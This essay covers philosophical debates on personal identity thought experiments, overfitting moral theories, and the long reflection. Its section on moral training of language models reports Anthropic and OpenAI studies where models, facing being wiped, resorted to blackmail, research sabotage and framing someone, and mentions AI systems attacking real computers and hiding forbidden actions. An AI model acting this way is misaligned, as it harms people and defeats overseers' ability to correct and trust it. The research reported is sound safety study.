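The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that imagined cases could settle questions about personal identity. Parfit quotes his complaint that people who ask what sameness of person requires in "unprecedented circumstances" assume that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". On this view, the phrase "the same person" developed among people who never divided into two, so its meaning may not determine whether it applies to people who do.

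Parfit replied that most of us react to these stories with strong beliefs about ourselves, not about words, and that these beliefs also apply to real lives. For example, many people believe that "Will that person be me?" must always have a yes-or-no answer. The stories are therefore a good way to discover what people believe. Parfit also argued that some of these beliefs are false, so he did not treat strong reactions as reliable.

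Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that thought experiments about personal identity usually leave out too much. In a proper experiment, the experimenter changes one thing and controls the rest. A philosopher who asks what we would say if people split like amoebae seldom mentions how often they split, whether anyone can predict or prevent it, or how marriage works. People in such a society might have a very different idea of what a person is. This is a good objection to stories about whole societies of splitting people, but it is weaker against Parfit's traveller, who is copied once in a world otherwise like ours. A singularity in which copying became routine would be closer to Wilkes's example.

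In 1970, Bernard Williams gave a more specific reason for doubt, using two stories. In the first, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, and the experimenter then gives $100,000 to one of the resulting people and tortures the other. If you were one of the two and could choose beforehand, you would probably want the money to go to the body with your memories. In the second, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories with another person's. You would probably be terrified, as if the victim would still be you. Yet the second story describes what happens to one of the two bodies in the first. Williams gave more weight to the fear, and concluded that a person stays with their body.

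Later survey results are less dramatic. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes a survey in which people rated, from 0 to 9, how far they agreed that a brain transplant patient had survived. The average was 5.95 if the transplant preserved the patient's memories and character, and 4.09 if it didn't. These averages are on opposite sides of the 4.5 midpoint, but close to it. In the story about painful treatment after memory loss, people tended to say that the patient survived, which conflicts with the 4.09 average.

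The paper's own experiments found no such conflict, which it explains by saying that people require very little for someone to survive. The first experiment excluded 784 of its 1,517 online participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks. Most of them may have been careless, but many people may also be unable to follow such stories well enough to judge them. Even if people's verdicts are consistent, they may all come from an undemanding idea of survival that works only because nobody has yet had two successors.

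In Parfit's best argument from duplication, surgeons move each half of his brain into a different body, and either half is enough to sustain his memories and character. If one half failed, most people would agree that he survived with the other. If both halves succeed, the two resulting people can't both be him, because they are different people. But his relation to each is just what it would have been if the other operation had failed, and it would be strange if the second success made the outcome as bad as death. Without having to decide whether either person is him, Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, not identity. He therefore thought that being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival.

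This argument is similar in form to Huemer's. It relies on the general principle that the value of your relation to one future person can't depend on whether an operation in another room succeeds. The principle is plausible, but people who believe identity is what matters will say that Parfit has simply assumed otherwise.

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, takes a view closer to Quine's. "The same person" could mean the one with the same body or the one with the same psychology, and Sider holds that there is no fact about which we mean. If so, philosophers can't discover which man owes the traveller's debt, but legislators could still decide. They would need to consider what each rule encourages. For example, if a court divided a prison sentence equally between a criminal and his copies, someone facing ten years could make 99 copies and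 serve only about five weeks.

### Fitting a theory to unreliable verdicts

The usual method for combining principles with judgements about cases is reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term. You start with some of each and, where they conflict, revise whichever seems less secure until everything fits together. The method permits someone thinking about the surgeon to give up a principle to keep a verdict, and it also permits Huemer to give up a verdict to keep his principles. Two careful people who start with different levels of confidence in the same intuitions may therefore end up with different theories and have no way to settle which is correct.

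Timothy Williamson warned of a further danger in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). Overfitting is a statistician's term for making a model so flexible that it matches the errors in the data. Suppose a quantity is really equal to *x*, but someone measures it at 1, 2 and 3 and gets 1, 2 and 3.5. The curve

*y* = 0.25*x*<sup>2</sup> + 0.25*x* + 0.5

passes exactly through all three readings, while the best straight line misses each of them slightly. At *x* = 10 the true value is 10. The straight line gives about 12 and the curve gives 28. An error of 0.5 in the data has become an error of 18 outside their range.

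Williamson thinks philosophers' verdicts often come from heuristics, quick mental rules that are usually right but sometimes go wrong. Philosophers who treat every verdict as reliable data then build complicated theories to fit the mistakes. This may have happened in population ethics. The Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people whose lives are very good. Some theorists avoid this conclusion by giving each extra life less value as the population grows. If people judge the larger population to be worse only because they can't imagine large numbers, these theorists have fitted their theory to a mistake.

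A statistician can detect overfitting by testing a curve on data not used to fit it. In ethics, a new case provides only another verdict, which may be wrong for the same reason as the earlier ones. But if moral truth is as complex as Muehlhauser and Helm think human values are, a philosopher who accepts only simple theories will miss it. Williamson's warning is most useful where there is separate evidence that a type of judgement is unreliable, as there is for judgements about very large numbers.

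### What happens when a language model gets moral training

Alexander described the moral sense as a classifier, a system that has learned from examples how to sort new cases. Researchers can experiment on such systems by choosing the examples, training a language model on them, and observing what it does in situations the examples didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where bad behaviour would help the model reach its goal. In one, a model working through a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Earlier models often resorted to blackmail. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

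| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in both sets of similar dilemmas, so the difference between 15% and 3% seems to come from the reasoning. The researchers got the third figure down to about 1% as well, but this took 28 times as much text as the advice did. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to match Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate was 19%.

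Training on imitations of the test also generalized poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. We would expect this from Alexander's argument, because many rules fit the same set of good actions, and a model may learn one that gives bad results elsewhere. Stating the reason for the actions can narrow down which rule it learns.

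The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, which are set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more disappointing result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on documents about AIs that choose badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two were usually about equal, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Unlike Anthropic,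 they did no safety training afterwards, and they used a different model and different documents, so their result doesn't refute Anthropic's. But it shows that good examples don't reliably carry over to more realistic situations.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are new tests of faults that researchers had already identified, a smaller step than going from advising people on their dilemmas to handling the model's own. Outside the laboratory, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer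 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. So even the recent methods have not made models behave well in every situation.

The experiments give some support to the idea that people, too, would do better in new conditions if they learned moral reasons instead of lists of approved acts, since Anthropic finds that AI assistants seem to behave in human-like ways by default. But the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human moral writing, which a child has not read, and the reasons may have worked by drawing on connections learned from it. The reasons a model gives also may not be the ones that produce its behaviour.

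The larger limit is that the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Nearly every moral theory condemns blackmail in those dilemmas, so the tests measure whether good behaviour carries over to new cases, not which theory is true. Someone could train one model on the total theory and another on the average theory, using only cases with a fixed population, and then ask both about the small and large futures. If the training worked, the models would give opposite answers, but that wouldn't show which future is better.

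### Whether to wait

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics was already inadequate for modern technology. It dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time, and assumed that people could not alter human nature or affect humanity's survival. Jonas argued that nuclear weapons, environmental damage and genetic engineering had made both possible. He proposed a new duty to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth, and thought that when the stakes are this high, people should give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones.

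Critics can reply that old principles only had to be applied to new facts. "Do not poison your neighbour's well" extends easily to a neighbour who will be born in two hundred years, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that it makes no moral difference when people live. This reply works for harm to people who will exist anyway, but less well for Jonas's main concern, which is whether there will be any people. Nobody wrongs a person by failing to create them, so he thought a duty to keep humanity going could not come from future people's rights. The total theory does imply such a duty, but it also implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The advice to heed gloomy forecasts has a separate problem, because people can usually make a gloomy forecast about refusing a technology too.

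A more recent proposal is to postpone irreversible choices until people understand ethics better. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill call this the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what future to aim for.

A simple calculation shows the appeal. Suppose people must choose between two permanent futures, each equally likely to be the right one, and that the wrong one is worth nothing. If they choose now, they have a 50% chance of being right. If waiting gives them a 10% chance of discovering the answer, and they guess otherwise, their chance of being right rises to

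0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Waiting is then worthwhile even if it destroys up to 9% of the value of either future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated that the part of the universe humanity could ever reach shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year. At that rate, a thousand years of delay would shrink it by about one part in five million.

Delay would harm people alive today far more. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived much longer with better technology. Someone who cares mainly about existing people could reasonably refuse to wait a thousand years for a future they will never see. Hanson has objected that only a very powerful world government could stop everyone from acting for so long, and that it might never give up its power, which would make the pause itself an irreversible choice.

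The calculation also depends on the 10%. People can hope to learn the answer only if reflection produces evidence, which would have to come from principles and thought experiments like Huemer's and Parfit's. Philosophers have known about the conflict between total and average welfare since Sidgwick's time and still disagree about it. They might do better with more time, more people and help from machines, or they might all come to agree because an argument is persuasive, whether or not it is right.

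Alexander's readers discussed the more modest rule of doing only what several moral systems support. One reader called it a good rule for anyone who lacks the power to reshape the world, which includes everyone now alive, but a poor guide for someone who has that power. Even for someone who has it, the rule might help with timing. If a government creates a trillion minds and later decides that the average theory was right, it can't undo its mistake without killing them. If it waits and later accepts the total theory, it can still create them, and has lost only the lives they would have had in the meantime.
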